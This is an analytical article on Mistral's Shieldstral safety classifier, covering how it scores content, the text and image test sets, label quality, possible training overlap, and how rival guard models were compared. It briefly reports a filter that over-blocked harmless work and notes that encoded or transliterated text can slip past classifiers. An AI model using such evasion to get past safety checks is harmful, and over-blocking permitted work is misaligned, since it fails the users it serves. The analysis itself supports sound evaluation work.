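# Shieldstral benchmark results against larger safety classifiers

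## What Shieldstral is and what Mistral reported

Shieldstral, made by the French AI company Mistral, is a safety classifier, a model that labels or scores content as safe or unsafe. It handles text, images, or the two together. It has about 3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training that determine a model's output. Models with more parameters generally need more memory and computation to classify each item. Mistral released Shieldstral on 4 August 2026 with open weights, so anyone can download the parameters and run the model on their own hardware. *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), Mistral's announcement, claims that the model matches much larger safety classifiers on text and sets a new high score on images and image-text pairs.

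Shieldstral's weights are available under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, and a technical report on the preprint server arXiv describes the method and measurements. Mistral's documentation entry, *Shieldstral 1.0* (2026), lists the model as a public preview with 3.8 billion parameters. Mistral's developer guide, *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*, says the company does not offer the model through its own API, so users have to host it themselves. One graphics card with 16 GB of memory is enough to run the model.

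### What a safety classifier does

A chatbot or similar product usually has one main language model that writes the replies. A safety classifier (also called a guard or guardrail model) is a separate model that checks the main model's input and output. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* describes the usual arrangement, in which the classifier checks the user's message before the main model processes it (prompt classification) and the reply before the user sees it (response classification). Eisele (2026), in *Shieldstral with Quarkus LangChain4j*, shows Java developers how to add Shieldstral to an AI service for both checks. Some classifiers also do refusal detection, which means deciding whether a reply declines the user's request.

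Every request passes through the classifier, so its delays, costs and mistakes add up quickly. A classifier can let harmful content through or block harmless content. The Decoder gives a recent example of the second mistake, the filter on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. According to the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the filter diverted between 8% and 9% of tasks to a less capable model. A medical physicist who often has to write the word "nuclear" at work found Fable 5 unusable.

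Most safety classifiers work from a fixed taxonomy, a list of harm categories that the model learned to recognise in training. Mistral objects that no single list is right for every product, since the same content can be fine in a cybersecurity research tool and harmful on a mental-health platform. Similarly, a games company may accept descriptions of sword fights that a company running a homework helper for small children would want to block. A classifier with one built-in category for violence gives both companies the same answer, and a company that wants to draw the line elsewhere has to retrain the model. Eisele makes the same complaint from a developer's perspective, but with a weaker example, which compares a customer who wants to reset a password with a user in a security lab who wants to reset a competitor's. The requests differ as well as the settings, so a fixed taxonomy might well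 tell them apart.

Shieldstral is policy-adaptive, meaning the operator supplies the policy (the rule that content is judged against) at the time of use, without retraining the model. The policy is a yes/no question in plain language. Before Shieldstral, in October 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models that also apply a developer's own written policy (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). Those models have 20 and 120 billion parameters and reason before they classify content. Shieldstral is much smaller and classifies content without reasoning first.

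### Precision, recall and F1

Nearly all the reported results are F1 scores, and F1 combines two simpler measures. Suppose that 1,000 messages reach a classifier and 100 of them are unsafe. The classifier flags 120 messages, of which 90 really are unsafe. Precision, the share of flagged items that are really unsafe, is 90/120, or 75%. Recall, the share of unsafe items that the classifier flags, is 90/100, or 90%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

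F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / 1.65 ≈ 0.818

or 81.8%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, which makes it hard to get a good score by neglecting one of them. A classifier that simply flagged all 1,000 messages would have perfect recall and 10% precision. The ordinary average of those is 55%, but the F1 is only 18.2%.

F1 ignores the 870 safe messages that the classifier correctly let through, so it depends heavily on the mix of safe and unsafe items. If the same classifier received 9,000 safe messages instead of 900 and made mistakes at the same rate, it would raise 300 false alarms instead of 30. Precision would drop to about 23% and F1 to about 37%. An F1 of 85% on a test set therefore doesn't predict performance on a live service where almost everything users write is harmless. F1 is useful mainly for comparing classifiers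 on the same items.

### How Shieldstral reaches a verdict

Each request starts with a fixed system message instructing the model to judge whether a document meets the requirements and to answer only yes or no. The operator fills in three other fields. According to Mistral's model card, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, the Instruct field sets the context and strictness, can also list categories to watch for, and normally stays the same across a product. The Query field holds the policy as a single yes/no question. The Document field holds the content, which can be a prompt, a response, a prompt with its response, or an image with or without text.

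In the card's example, the Instruct field specifies a strict moderator with a low tolerance, and the Query is whether the content promotes physical violence. The Document is a short exchange in which a user asks how to hurt someone without being caught and the assistant begins to help.

A language model normally writes its reply one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and each token takes a forward pass, a full run of the input through the network. Shieldstral needs only one forward pass. At the end of it the network has produced a number, called a logit, for every token that could come next, with higher numbers for likelier tokens. The scoring code picks out the number for "yes" and the number for "no", ignores all the others, and computes

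s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

The result lies between 0 and 1. In Mistral's tests, content with a score above 0.5 counted as unsafe.

In the example above, suppose z_yes is 2.0 and z_no is 0.5, which are invented values. The exponentials are about 7.39 and 1.65, so s = 7.39 / 9.04 ≈ 0.82, and the exchange counts as unsafe under the policy on violence. If we keep the document but change the Query to whether the content is sexually explicit, the same network might produce −1.0 for "yes" and 2.0 for "no". Then s = 0.37 / 7.76 ≈ 0.05, and the exchange passes under that policy.

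The score depends only on the difference between z_yes and z_no, because the formula is equivalent to s = 1 / (1 + exp(z_no − z_yes)). Mistral's announcement describes these values as logits, while the code on the model card uses log-probabilities. Both give the same score, because a token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant that is the same for every token.

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier picks whichever answer has the larger number. Operators can choose another threshold. Raising it to 0.9 would let the exchange in the example through, and a higher threshold generally means fewer false alarms and more misses. Mistral describes the score as calibrated, which would mean that about 80% of items scoring around 0.8 violate the policy. F1 at a single threshold does not measure calibration, so operators who want to rank content by score or set a threshold carefully would need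 to check it on their own data.

Some practical consequences follow from the format:

- The score measures how strongly the model favours "yes", and what "yes" means depends on the question. One of the questions in Mistral's announcement is whether an image is safe to show to a minor. There a high score is good news, and code that blocks everything above 0.5 would block the wrong images.
- Each call answers one question. Mistral advises one query per policy, so an operator with ten separate policies makes ten calls for each piece of content. The alternative is to list the categories in the Instruct field and ask broadly whether the content is unsafe. That takes one call, but the answer does not show which category was the problem.
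- The code looks for "yes" and "no" among the twenty likeliest tokens only. If neither is there, the version for a hosted server returns exactly 0.5, and since the rule is "greater than 0.5" the content passes. This should be very rare in a model trained to give just those two answers.

The card also describes the model as less reliable on languages and subjects that the training data covered thinly, text encoded or transliterated to get past a filter, and very long documents. Mistral trained the model on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens and recommends staying within that length.

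### The reported results

Mistral itself compared Shieldstral with ten other safety classifiers and reported three main averages. The number at the end of a model's name is its approximate size in billions of parameters.

| Tests | Shieldstral, F1 (%) | Best other model, F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Text, average | 84.9 | GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, 84.9 |
| Images and image-text pairs, average | 83.8 | OmniGuard-7B, 77.6 |
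| Adaptability test | 91.3 | GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, 94.1 |

On text, Shieldstral ties with the smaller of OpenAI's two models. The Decoder lists two other models close behind, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B at 84.0% and Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5-Safety-4B at 83.3%. A gap of one or two points in an average over many test sets is weak evidence for ranking these models. Meta's LlamaGuard-4-12B is far lower, at 69.1%, which suggests that size alone explains little of the ranking.

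The lead is wider on images, at a little over six points. The average weights three test sets equally, and Shieldstral comes first on two of them.

Mistral created the adaptability test from generated examples for policies that differ from the categories used in training, so it bears most directly on the claim that operators can write new rules at will. Shieldstral comes third, behind OpenAI's model and just behind Nemotron, which scored 91.8%. Mistral responds that both of those models write a long chain of reasoning before they classify anything, whereas Shieldstral produces a single token. This saves computation, which is an advantage for a check that runs on every message, but it doesn't make Shieldstral more accurate.

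### Three times or seven times

Accounts of the release differ on how much larger the compared models are and on whether Shieldstral matches or outperforms them. The technical report says Shieldstral matches or outperforms models "nearly 7×" its size on text. Mistral's announcement says in one line that it "matches" models up to seven times its size and in another that it "outperforms" them. SiliconANGLE's *Mistral introduces Shieldstral to provide lightweight policy-aware moderation for AI models* (2026) reported the next day that Shieldstral outperforms models up to seven times its size. The Decoder's article opens with a comparison to models "three times its size", a figure it credits to the paper, but later says Shieldstral ties a model nearly seven times larger.

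The figure of seven times comes from dividing 20 billion parameters by 3 billion, which gives 6.7 (with the documentation's count of 3.8 billion, the ratio is a little over five). Only one model in the comparison is that big, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B. The next largest, LlamaGuard-4-12B, is four times the size of Shieldstral. Shieldstral ties with GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B on the text average and loses to it on the adaptability test. The image tests offer no comparison between the two, because OpenAI's model takes only text. "Matches" is a fair description of the text result, but "outperforms" is true only of some individual test sets and of the smaller rivals, not of the overall scores against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B.

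The source of the "three times" figure is unclear. It may come from an earlier wording of the technical report, but The Decoder's article mentions no earlier version. The figure is a defensible description of the results, and more conservative than Mistral's. Three times Shieldstral's size is about 9 billion parameters, and Shieldstral has a higher text average than every rival with 7 to 9 billion.

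## The thirteen text test sets

Mistral's technical report, *Shieldstral* (2026), evaluates the model on 16 test sets, of which 13 are text and three contain images. Five of the text sets have separate splits for prompts and responses, so the text sets give 18 F1 scores. The image sets bring the total to 21. The text sets hold 87,494 samples, more than four fifths of them in two multilingual sets. The other eleven text sets are in English.

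Mistral made none of the text sets. For nine of the English sets, its sample counts match those in *WildGuard* (2024), where Rao, Han and colleagues tested their own safety classifier of the same name. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on Alibaba's classifier, generally follows the same setup for English, so these sets have become something of a standard for comparing safety classifiers.

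### Chatbot messages and web text

ToxicChat (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is a random sample of opening messages that people typed into the public demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, over two weeks in March and April 2023. Four of the researchers labelled the messages as toxic or not. The toxic label covers offensive, sexist and hateful language and some other undesired content. It also covers jailbreaks, messages that try to trick a chatbot into ignoring its rules, even when the wording looks harmless.

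To save work, the researchers used an automated toxicity scorer, Perspective API, to set aside 4,668 messages as almost certainly harmless. They estimated from a trial that this would miss one toxic message in 48. The whole collection has 10,166 messages, 7.1% of them toxic. Mistral used 2,853 messages, the same number as in the human-labelled part of the test half, where 12.7% are toxic.

In the trial on 720 messages, the annotators agreed 96.11% of the time. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because about 93% of the messages were harmless. Two people who each marked 7.22% of the messages as toxic at random (the rate in the trial) would agree on 86.6% of them.

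In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) released the 1,680 texts of the OpenAI Moderation set, which come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and from language models. They trained OpenAI's moderation system partly on customer traffic but kept that data private, so the set contains none of it. Classifiers receive the texts as prompts, although a passage from a web page is usually not a request to an assistant.

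OpenAI labelled the texts under its own taxonomy of sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, with separate labels for the most severe forms of the first three. Under this taxonomy, 522 texts are unsafe and 1,158 are safe. Erotic writing counts as unsafe even when it depicts nothing illegal. Medical and sex-education material counts as safe, as does hate speech quoted for commentary. The taxonomy has no category for fraud, malware or drugs.

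### Harmful requests and jailbreaks

WildGuardTest has 1,725 prompts, each with a response. Rao and colleagues had GPT-4 write harmful requests on topics such as cyberattacks, copyright violations and social stereotypes, along with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about striking a match safely. They then turned some of both kinds into jailbreaks by combining tricks found in real chatbot conversations. Several language models wrote the responses after being told either to comply or to refuse.

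Three crowdworkers judged every pair on three questions: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. The majority decided the label. The researchers also reread the items on which GPT-4 disagreed with the majority. They report agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement that random labelling would produce. Kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees. It was 0.72 for refusals, 0.55 for harmful prompts and 0.50 for harmful responses. About 46% of the prompts are harmful, which puts P_e near 0.50, so a kappa of 0.55 means two annotators agreed on roughly 78% of the prompts. ToxicChat's 96.11% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.71, if it is an average over pairs of annotators. Majority voting removes some of the noise, but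 a label that one in three annotators rejected is an unreliable basis for ranking classifiers that differ by a point.

*HarmBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark for automated red teaming, in which programs search for prompts that make a language model misbehave, and compared 18 attack methods on 33 models. Rao and colleagues turned the material into two tests for classifiers, with a combined 841 samples, which matches Mistral's total. One test has 239 requests, all harmful. The other has 602 requests with responses, and 273 of the responses are harmful. Most of the requests in this second test are jailbreaks generated by automatic attack methods.

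*SimpleSafetyTests* (2023) provides the smallest of the 13 sets, with 100 English prompts that the researchers wrote by hand. All of them are harmful, and they cover areas such as child abuse, self-harm and scams.

False alarms are impossible in a test without harmless items. Precision is then always 100%, and F1 depends only on recall R:

F1 = 2R / (1 + R)

A classifier that misses 24 of the 239 HarmBench prompts, a tenth of them, still scores 94.7%, and one that flags everything scores 100%. Both prompt tests were also close to solved long before Shieldstral, since Rao and colleagues measured 100% for GPT-4 on each in 2024. The tests can identify a classifier that misses obvious requests, but they are little help in ranking good ones.

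### Labelled responses

BeaverTails tests whether a classifier can judge a model's responses. Some of its prompts come from HH-RLHF, a public collection that includes people's attempts to provoke an AI assistant into bad behaviour. Alpaca-7B, an early open model, wrote the responses, and human annotators labelled them under 14 categories, which include animal abuse, controversial political topics and non-violent unethical behaviour. The published test portion has about 33,400 items. Rao and colleagues cut it to 3,021, of which 1,733 are harmful. Mistral reports the same number of items.

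SafeRLHF shares its prompts with BeaverTails, but each prompt has two responses, which human annotators compared. *Safe RLHF* (2023), which Mistral cites for the set, is about training language models under a safety constraint, so testing classifiers is a secondary use of this set too. Rao and colleagues selected 1,000 prompts that have one safe and one unsafe response, which makes 2,000 items. Because of this pairing, a classifier gains nothing by judging only the prompt.

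*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests whether chatbots refuse too much, using 250 safe prompts that such a chatbot might wrongly refuse and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. A typical safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. The original set has no labelled responses. Rao and colleagues generated some with several language models and had people label them, keeping 446 for harm and 449 for refusal. Mistral lists 449 samples.

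The WildGuard paper contradicts itself on how many of the 446 responses are harmful. Its text gives 368 harmful and 78 harmless, while its table gives the reverse. The table is almost certainly right. The refusal labels cover nearly the same number of responses and mark only 271 as complying with the request. Since refusals are rarely harmful, 368 harmful responses are hardly possible.

The last set in this group is Qwen3GuardTest, from which Mistral used 1,059 English responses. It comes from Alibaba, which also makes a classifier that competes with Shieldstral.

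### Two versions of Aegis

The two Aegis sets come from Nvidia, another company with classifiers in the comparison. For *AEGIS*, Ghosh, Varshney and Galinkin (2024) collected about 26,000 exchanges between people and language models and had human annotators label them. Their taxonomy has 13 main risk categories and nine rarer ones. It includes profanity and a "Needs Caution" label for ambiguous cases. Mistral used 359 prompts, 233 harmful and 126 harmless. Like some BeaverTails prompts, they come from HH-RLHF.

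*Aegis2.0* (Ghosh and Varshney, 2025) describes a larger successor with 34,248 samples and a revised taxonomy of 12 top-level hazards and nine finer subcategories. People labelled the data with help from a "jury" of several language models, which assessed whether the responses were safe. A classifier's score on the response split therefore partly measures its agreement with other language models. Mistral used 1,928 samples from this set, including both prompts and responses.

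### How much harmless content the sets contain

Rao and colleagues give class counts for the nine sets they used. The last column below shows the F1 of a classifier that flags every item, calculated from those counts.

| Split | Harmless | Harmful | Share harmful | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat prompts | 2,491 | 362 | 12.7% | 22.5% |
| WildGuardTest responses | 1,467 | 299 | 16.9% | 29.0% |
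| XSTest responses | 368 | 78 | 17.5% | 29.8% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,158 | 522 | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| HarmBench responses | 329 | 273 | 45.3% | 62.4% |
| WildGuardTest prompts | 946 | 810 | 46.1% | 63.1% |
| SafeRLHF responses | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| BeaverTails responses | 1,288 | 1,733 | 57.4% | 72.9% |
| Aegis prompts | 126 | 233 | 64.9% | 78.7% |
| HarmBench prompts | 0 | 239 | 100% | 100% |
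| SimpleSafetyTests | 0 | 100 | 100% | 100% |

(The counts for WildGuardTest add up to slightly more than 1,725, so its percentages are approximate.)

An F1 of 85% is a far better result on ToxicChat than on Aegis, where flagging every item scores 78.7%. On SafeRLHF, WildGuard scored 64.2% in Rao and colleagues' own tests, below the 66.7% that comes from flagging everything. That doesn't make WildGuard useless on such content, because F1 penalizes over-flagging only lightly when half the items are harmful.

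Even ToxicChat has more harmful content than some live services. When Markov and colleagues sampled OpenAI's production traffic at random, about 3.4% of the samples received at least one label for undesired content.

### Sets in many languages

According to *PolyGuard* (2025), its test set has about 29,000 samples in 17 languages and combines natural conversations with human-checked machine translations. The labels cover harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals, as in WildGuardTest. *PL-Guard* (2025), which presents a Polish safety benchmark, describes the PolyGuard data as mostly WildGuard's and heavily dependent on machine translation.

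Mistral's count of 29,240 samples divides evenly into 1,720 for each of the 17 languages, only five fewer than WildGuardTest has in English. The two sets therefore probably contain nearly the same items, and they account for four of the 18 text splits. A classifier whose definition of harm matches WildGuard's benefits on all four, and a questionable label in the original can reappear in every language.

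RTP-LX is the largest set, with 42,239 samples in 28 languages and separate splits for prompts and completions (the text that continues a prompt). It extends RealToxicityPrompts, an English collection of about 100,000 sentence-length prompts from the web. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) reports that professionals translated some of the prompts from English, while others were written by hand to provoke culturally specific toxic text. Because the set is meant to draw out toxic text, it probably leans heavily towards harmful items.

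The idea of harm is also narrower here. The survey *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024), which covers RTP-LX, defines toxicity as disrespectful, rude or unreasonable text that makes people leave a discussion. A polite request for help committing fraud would not be toxic by that definition.

PolyGuard and RTP-LX both include languages that Shieldstral does not officially support. Mistral lists 12 supported languages, which do not include Czech and Hindi, both in PolyGuard, or at least 16 of the 28 languages in RTP-LX. Low scores in unsupported languages would not contradict Mistral's description of the model, but they would matter to anyone planning to use it in those languages.

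### Why no classifier can agree with every set

Suppose two test sets both contain legal erotic stories, but one labels them unsafe and the other labels them safe. A classifier with a single fixed definition of harm labels the stories the same way in both sets, so it gets them wrong in one. If such stories make up 10% of each set, the classifier's error rates on the two sets must add up to at least 10%.

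Conflicts like this are easy to find among the 13 sets. OpenAI's taxonomy counts erotic writing as unsafe, and Aegis counts profanity. WildGuardTest and HarmBench include requests that violate copyright, which OpenAI's taxonomy has no category for. Rao and colleagues warn that a classifier built on another taxonomy may score lower on their own test, WildGuardTest, simply because its developers defined harm differently.

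In their measurements, OpenAI's moderation tool scored 79.0% on the OpenAI Moderation set, the best result of any classifier they tried, including GPT-4, but 9.6% on the HarmBench prompts. The tool checks for text that is itself hateful, sexual or violent, and a calmly worded request for illegal help may be none of these.

Scores also depend on how borderline content is counted. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe, which its strict mode counts as unsafe and its loose mode counts as safe. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the 8-billion-parameter model does best in strict mode on five of the seven English prompt sets, but in loose mode on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation. It scores about 69% on those two in strict mode. The reported average of 90.0%, which takes the better mode for each set, implies that the same model scores about 82% on them in loose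 mode, some 13 points higher.

A policy-adaptive classifier can avoid part of this conflict, because the operator can describe a different standard for each test. Mistral also prepared Shieldstral for differences between datasets by using the Instruct field during training to request strict judgment on adversarial jailbreaks, moderate judgment on general safety data and lenient judgment on data about response quality. The model can therefore apply different standards to similar content, provided the instruction describes the annotators' standard. This doesn't help with items on which the annotators disagreed.

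### Held-out items and unfamiliar sources

A held-out item is one that the developer did not use in training, but it can still come from the same source as the training data, with the same kind of users, the same prompt style and the same annotators. Lin and colleagues, for example, split ToxicChat at random into a training half and a test half. The halves share no messages, but all the messages come from the same two weeks of the same demo, and the same four people labelled them. A classifier trained on one half can learn the annotators' habits and apply them to the other.

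Lin and colleagues trained a small language model, RoBERTa-base, on ToxicChat's training half and got an F1 of 72.1% on the test messages. They also trained separate copies on six other datasets, most of them about toxic language. The best of those reached 51.6%, and a copy trained on all six combined reached 42.7%.

Rao and colleagues found something similar in WildGuard, a larger model. Its training data included 1,888 real messages to chatbots, about 2% of the total, partly from a collection by LMSYS, the group that also hosted the Vicuna demo. Leaving those messages out lowered WildGuard's F1 on ToxicChat by 10.3 points. They also tested BeaverDam, a classifier trained on BeaverTails. It had the best score in the comparison on BeaverTails, 89.9%, but only 58.4% on the HarmBench responses, where WildGuard reached 86.3%.

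Mistral says it held all evaluation samples out of training. Its technical report describes training on 45.2 million text samples from open-source data on safety, toxicity, hate speech, jailbreaks and related subjects, but does not name the datasets. At least seven of the 13 test sets have a training portion that Mistral could have used: ToxicChat, WildGuardTest, Aegis, Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails, SafeRLHF and PolyGuard.

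If Mistral's statement is accurate, Shieldstral's scores don't come from memorising the answers to test items. The model may still have trained on other items from the same datasets, in which case its scores on those sets probably overstate how well it would do on content from a new source. The missing list doesn't prove that Mistral used any particular dataset, but a collection this large and broad probably includes some of the seven. Mistral did use validation data from Aegis 2.0 to choose the final version of the model. This has a much weaker effect than training on the data, but it still favours versions that do well on that source.

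The sources also overlap. BeaverTails, SafeRLHF and Aegis all use prompts from HH-RLHF, and WildGuard's training data includes 3,099 prompts from the training portion of Aegis. WildGuard's training data also imitates the ten types of safe prompt in XSTest, so a model could learn the style of XSTest without training on any of its prompts. A model might also train on an English sentence from RealToxicityPrompts and then be tested on its Korean translation in RTP-LX. A search for identical text would miss that overlap, and Mistral does not explain how it checked for overlap.

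Some of Mistral's data preparation works against this advantage. Before training, Mistral had an open-source language model relabel the public data and removed samples where the new label differed from the original. This probably removed some of the annotators' more idiosyncratic decisions, so Shieldstral had fewer source-specific labeling habits to learn. Rival classifiers can also benefit from familiar sources. WildGuard, for example, was trained on the training set that matches WildGuardTest. A benefit that several classifiers share would inflate their absolute scores more than the gaps between them.

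Scores on sets released only for testing, such as OpenAI Moderation and XSTest, are more useful to an operator with a new kind of content. With a list of Shieldstral's training datasets, the operator could tell which of the other scores deserve the same weight.

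## The rival classifiers and the rules of the comparison

Mistral compared Shieldstral with ten other classifiers. Eight are relevant mainly to the text results, and the other two, OmniGuard and ShieldGemma 2, mainly to the image results, though Mistral also tested OmniGuard on text. The eight range in age from two months to more than two years, and Mistral tested some of them on languages or types of harm that their developers hadn't designed them for. Mistral also had to choose settings for each one, and a few of those choices change scores by more than the gaps between the leading models.

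### The text rivals

OpenAI released GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a fine-tuned version of its general-purpose open model gpt-oss-20b, on 29 October 2025. The model reasons from a written policy to a verdict. OpenAI says that this reasoning takes time and computation, and that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled samples can still be more accurate. Shieldstral was trained on about 54 million samples, so its tie with OpenAI's model on text is less surprising than the difference in size suggests.

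Nemotron-3.5-Content-Safety-4B is the newest rival and the one most like Shieldstral. According to Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), Nvidia built it on Google's Gemma-3-4B-it and released it on 2 June 2026. It accepts text and one image, labels the prompt and the response as safe or unsafe, and can list the categories violated. An operator can supply a custom policy and switch on a short reasoning trace before the labels.

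Google's ShieldGemma-9B is much older. *ShieldGemma* (July 2024) presents a family of classifiers with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, all based on Gemma 2. They cover four types of harm: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, harassment and hate speech. Like Shieldstral, ShieldGemma gives a score. Mistral is inconsistent about whether ShieldGemma is policy-adaptive. *Shieldstral* marks it as adaptive in the list of rivals, but names only Shieldstral, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B and Nemotron 3.5 as adaptive when discussing the adaptability test.

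Mistral lists Nvidia's older classifier, Nemotron-Safety-8B, as non-adaptive, which is questionable. Its standard instruction contains 23 categories, but operators can add hazards that were absent from training, according to Nvidia's *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard-8B-v3* (2025). The model may not apply new categories well, but if Mistral gave it only the standard list on the adaptability test, its score there understates what an operator could get from it. Nvidia released the model on 28 October 2025 and built it on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *CultureGuard* (2025) describes its training data, 386,000 samples in nine languages. The model returns safe or unsafe labels and a list of violated categories.

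The other four rivals have fixed taxonomies. Alibaba trained Qwen3Guard-8B from an instruction-tuned Qwen3 model on more than 1.19 million samples. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes its output as a label (safe, controversial or unsafe) and a harm category, plus, for responses, whether the reply is a refusal. The model's instruction includes a written policy, but the policy is Alibaba's, and operators can adjust only how controversial items are treated. Meta's LlamaGuard-4-12B, from 2025, accepts text and images and returns a label.

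WildGuard-7B dates from June 2024 and, according to its paper, labels harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals. PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, a Qwen-based model from April 2025, does similar labeling in 17 languages. *PolyGuard* reports a training set of 1.91 million conversations. Most of it is WildGuard data, and *PL-Guard* reports that PolyGuard's developers converted that data's harm categories to Llama Guard's.

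| Model | Date | Output | Policy-adaptive, according to Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | October 2025 | Reasoning and label | Yes |
| LlamaGuard-4-12B | 2025 | Label | No |
| ShieldGemma-9B | July 2024 | Score | Yes |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | October 2025 | Label | No |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | October 2025 | Label | No |
| WildGuard-7B | June 2024 | Label | No |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | April 2025 | Label | No |
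| Nemotron-3.5-Content-Safety-4B | June 2026 | Label, with optional reasoning | Yes |

Some low averages reflect a mismatch between model and test. In Alibaba's measurements, WildGuard scored 93.9% on the English prompts of RTP-LX and 17.3% on the Arabic ones. WildGuardTest includes copyright violations, a category ShieldGemma lacks. Beating WildGuard and ShieldGemma on a broad multilingual average is a much weaker result than beating Nemotron 3.5 or Qwen3Guard.

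### Total size, active size and length of output

*Shieldstral* describes the model as the smallest in the comparison, with 3 billion parameters against 4 to 20 billion for the rivals. Mistral's documentation gives 3.8 billion for Shieldstral, and Nvidia gives 4 billion for Nemotron 3.5. Shieldstral is therefore about 5% smaller than Nemotron 3.5, not 25% smaller as the labels "3B" and "4B" suggest. Shieldstral uses fewer parameters for text alone, because operators can leave out the part of the model that processes images.

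The comparison with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B is more complicated because the model is a mixture of experts. In an ordinary (dense) network, every parameter takes part in processing every token. Each of this model's 24 layers instead contains 32 parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks only four of them to process each token.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) breaks down the parameters of the base model. The expert layers hold 19.12 billion, the attention layers (which relate tokens to one another) 0.64 billion, and the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back 1.16 billion. Four experts out of 32 is one eighth, and OpenAI counts only the output half of the conversion tables as active. The number of active parameters per token is therefore

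19.12/8 + 1.16/2 + 0.64 = 2.39 + 0.58 + 0.64 = 3.61 billion

out of a total of 20.9 billion. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the page for the larger of the two safety models, confirms the rounded figures for the smaller one: 21 billion in total and 3.6 billion active. So for each token, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B uses slightly fewer parameters than Shieldstral. The ratio of "nearly 7×" in Mistral's report is true of total parameters only.

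A mixture-of-experts model's computation depends on its active parameters, but its memory use depends on the total because all the experts have to be loaded, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains for a similar model. *GPT-OSS-20B* (2025), a deployment study, reports that 17.3% of the parameters in OpenAI's base model are active. The study compares the model with dense models of 32 and 34 billion parameters, so it supports the idea that a mixture of experts is efficient for its total size, but it doesn't show how the model compares with a dense one of 3 or 4 billion.

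Even in memory, the difference is well below a factor of seven. OpenAI stores most of the weights at 4.25 bits per parameter, so the base model's file is 12.8 GiB, or about 13.7 GB. Shieldstral's 3.8 billion weights take 16 bits each, or about 7.6 GB in total. OpenAI's model therefore needs less than twice as much storage, and both companies say 16 GB of memory is enough. Mistral also gives instructions for compressing Shieldstral and mentions a trade-off between size and performance.

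Shieldstral's clearest advantage is its short output. A model can process all its input tokens in one forward pass, but it needs another pass for each additional token it writes. Suppose that a policy and a message together take 600 tokens, and that GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B writes 400 tokens of reasoning and verdict (both numbers are invented). Shieldstral processes 600 tokens using 3.8 billion parameters per token, and OpenAI's model processes about 1,000 using 3.6 billion. OpenAI's model therefore does only about 1.6 times as much arithmetic. But it has to make 400 passes one after another, while Shieldstral makes one, so the difference in waiting time is likely to be far larger.

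This advantage shrinks if an operator has many policies, because Shieldstral needs a separate call for each. GPT-OSS-Safeguard can apply several policies in one answer, though not very reliably. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the 20-billion-parameter model got the labels for all the supplied policies right on 43.6% of the items in an internal test.

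Nemotron 3.5 ran without reasoning on the public text tests, so it output only a few short labels. Mistral objects that rivals write long reasoning traces, but this applies to Nemotron only on the adaptability test, and Nvidia calls those traces concise.

### The settings and whom they help

Mistral reports Qwen3Guard's score as the average of its strict and loose modes. Averaging avoids picking the better mode after seeing the results, but operators have to use one mode or the other. The table below uses Alibaba's own scores for Qwen3Guard-8B on the ten English splits for which Mistral's model card also gives results.

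| Treatment of controversial items | Mean F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Always unsafe (strict) | 84.4 |
| Always safe (loose) | 86.0 |
| Average of strict and loose | 85.2 |
| Better mode for each split | 87.2 |

Shieldstral's mean on the same ten splits is also 87.2%. Picking the better mode for each split, as Alibaba does in its own averages, favors Qwen3Guard, because an operator with new content would not know in advance which mode fits.

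The averaging matters most on RTP-LX prompts, where Alibaba reports a strict score of 85.0% and the loose score works out to about 49%. Mistral's averaged figure is 67.3%. If the text average weights all 18 splits equally, using strict mode on this split alone would raise Qwen3Guard's average by about one point, which would erase Shieldstral's lead of 0.9. Across the 16 splits for which Alibaba gives both modes, using strict mode throughout also beats the average of the two by more than a point, so the effect doesn't depend on choosing a mode for each split. Shieldstral's narrow lead over Qwen3Guard is therefore largely a result of how Mistral counted the controversial label.

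Shieldstral has a comparable setting, since users can ask for strict, moderate or lenient judgment in the Instruct field. The notes to Mistral's results give the threshold but not the instructions used on each test set. If Mistral matched the strictness to each set, Shieldstral had an adjustment that Qwen3Guard did not.

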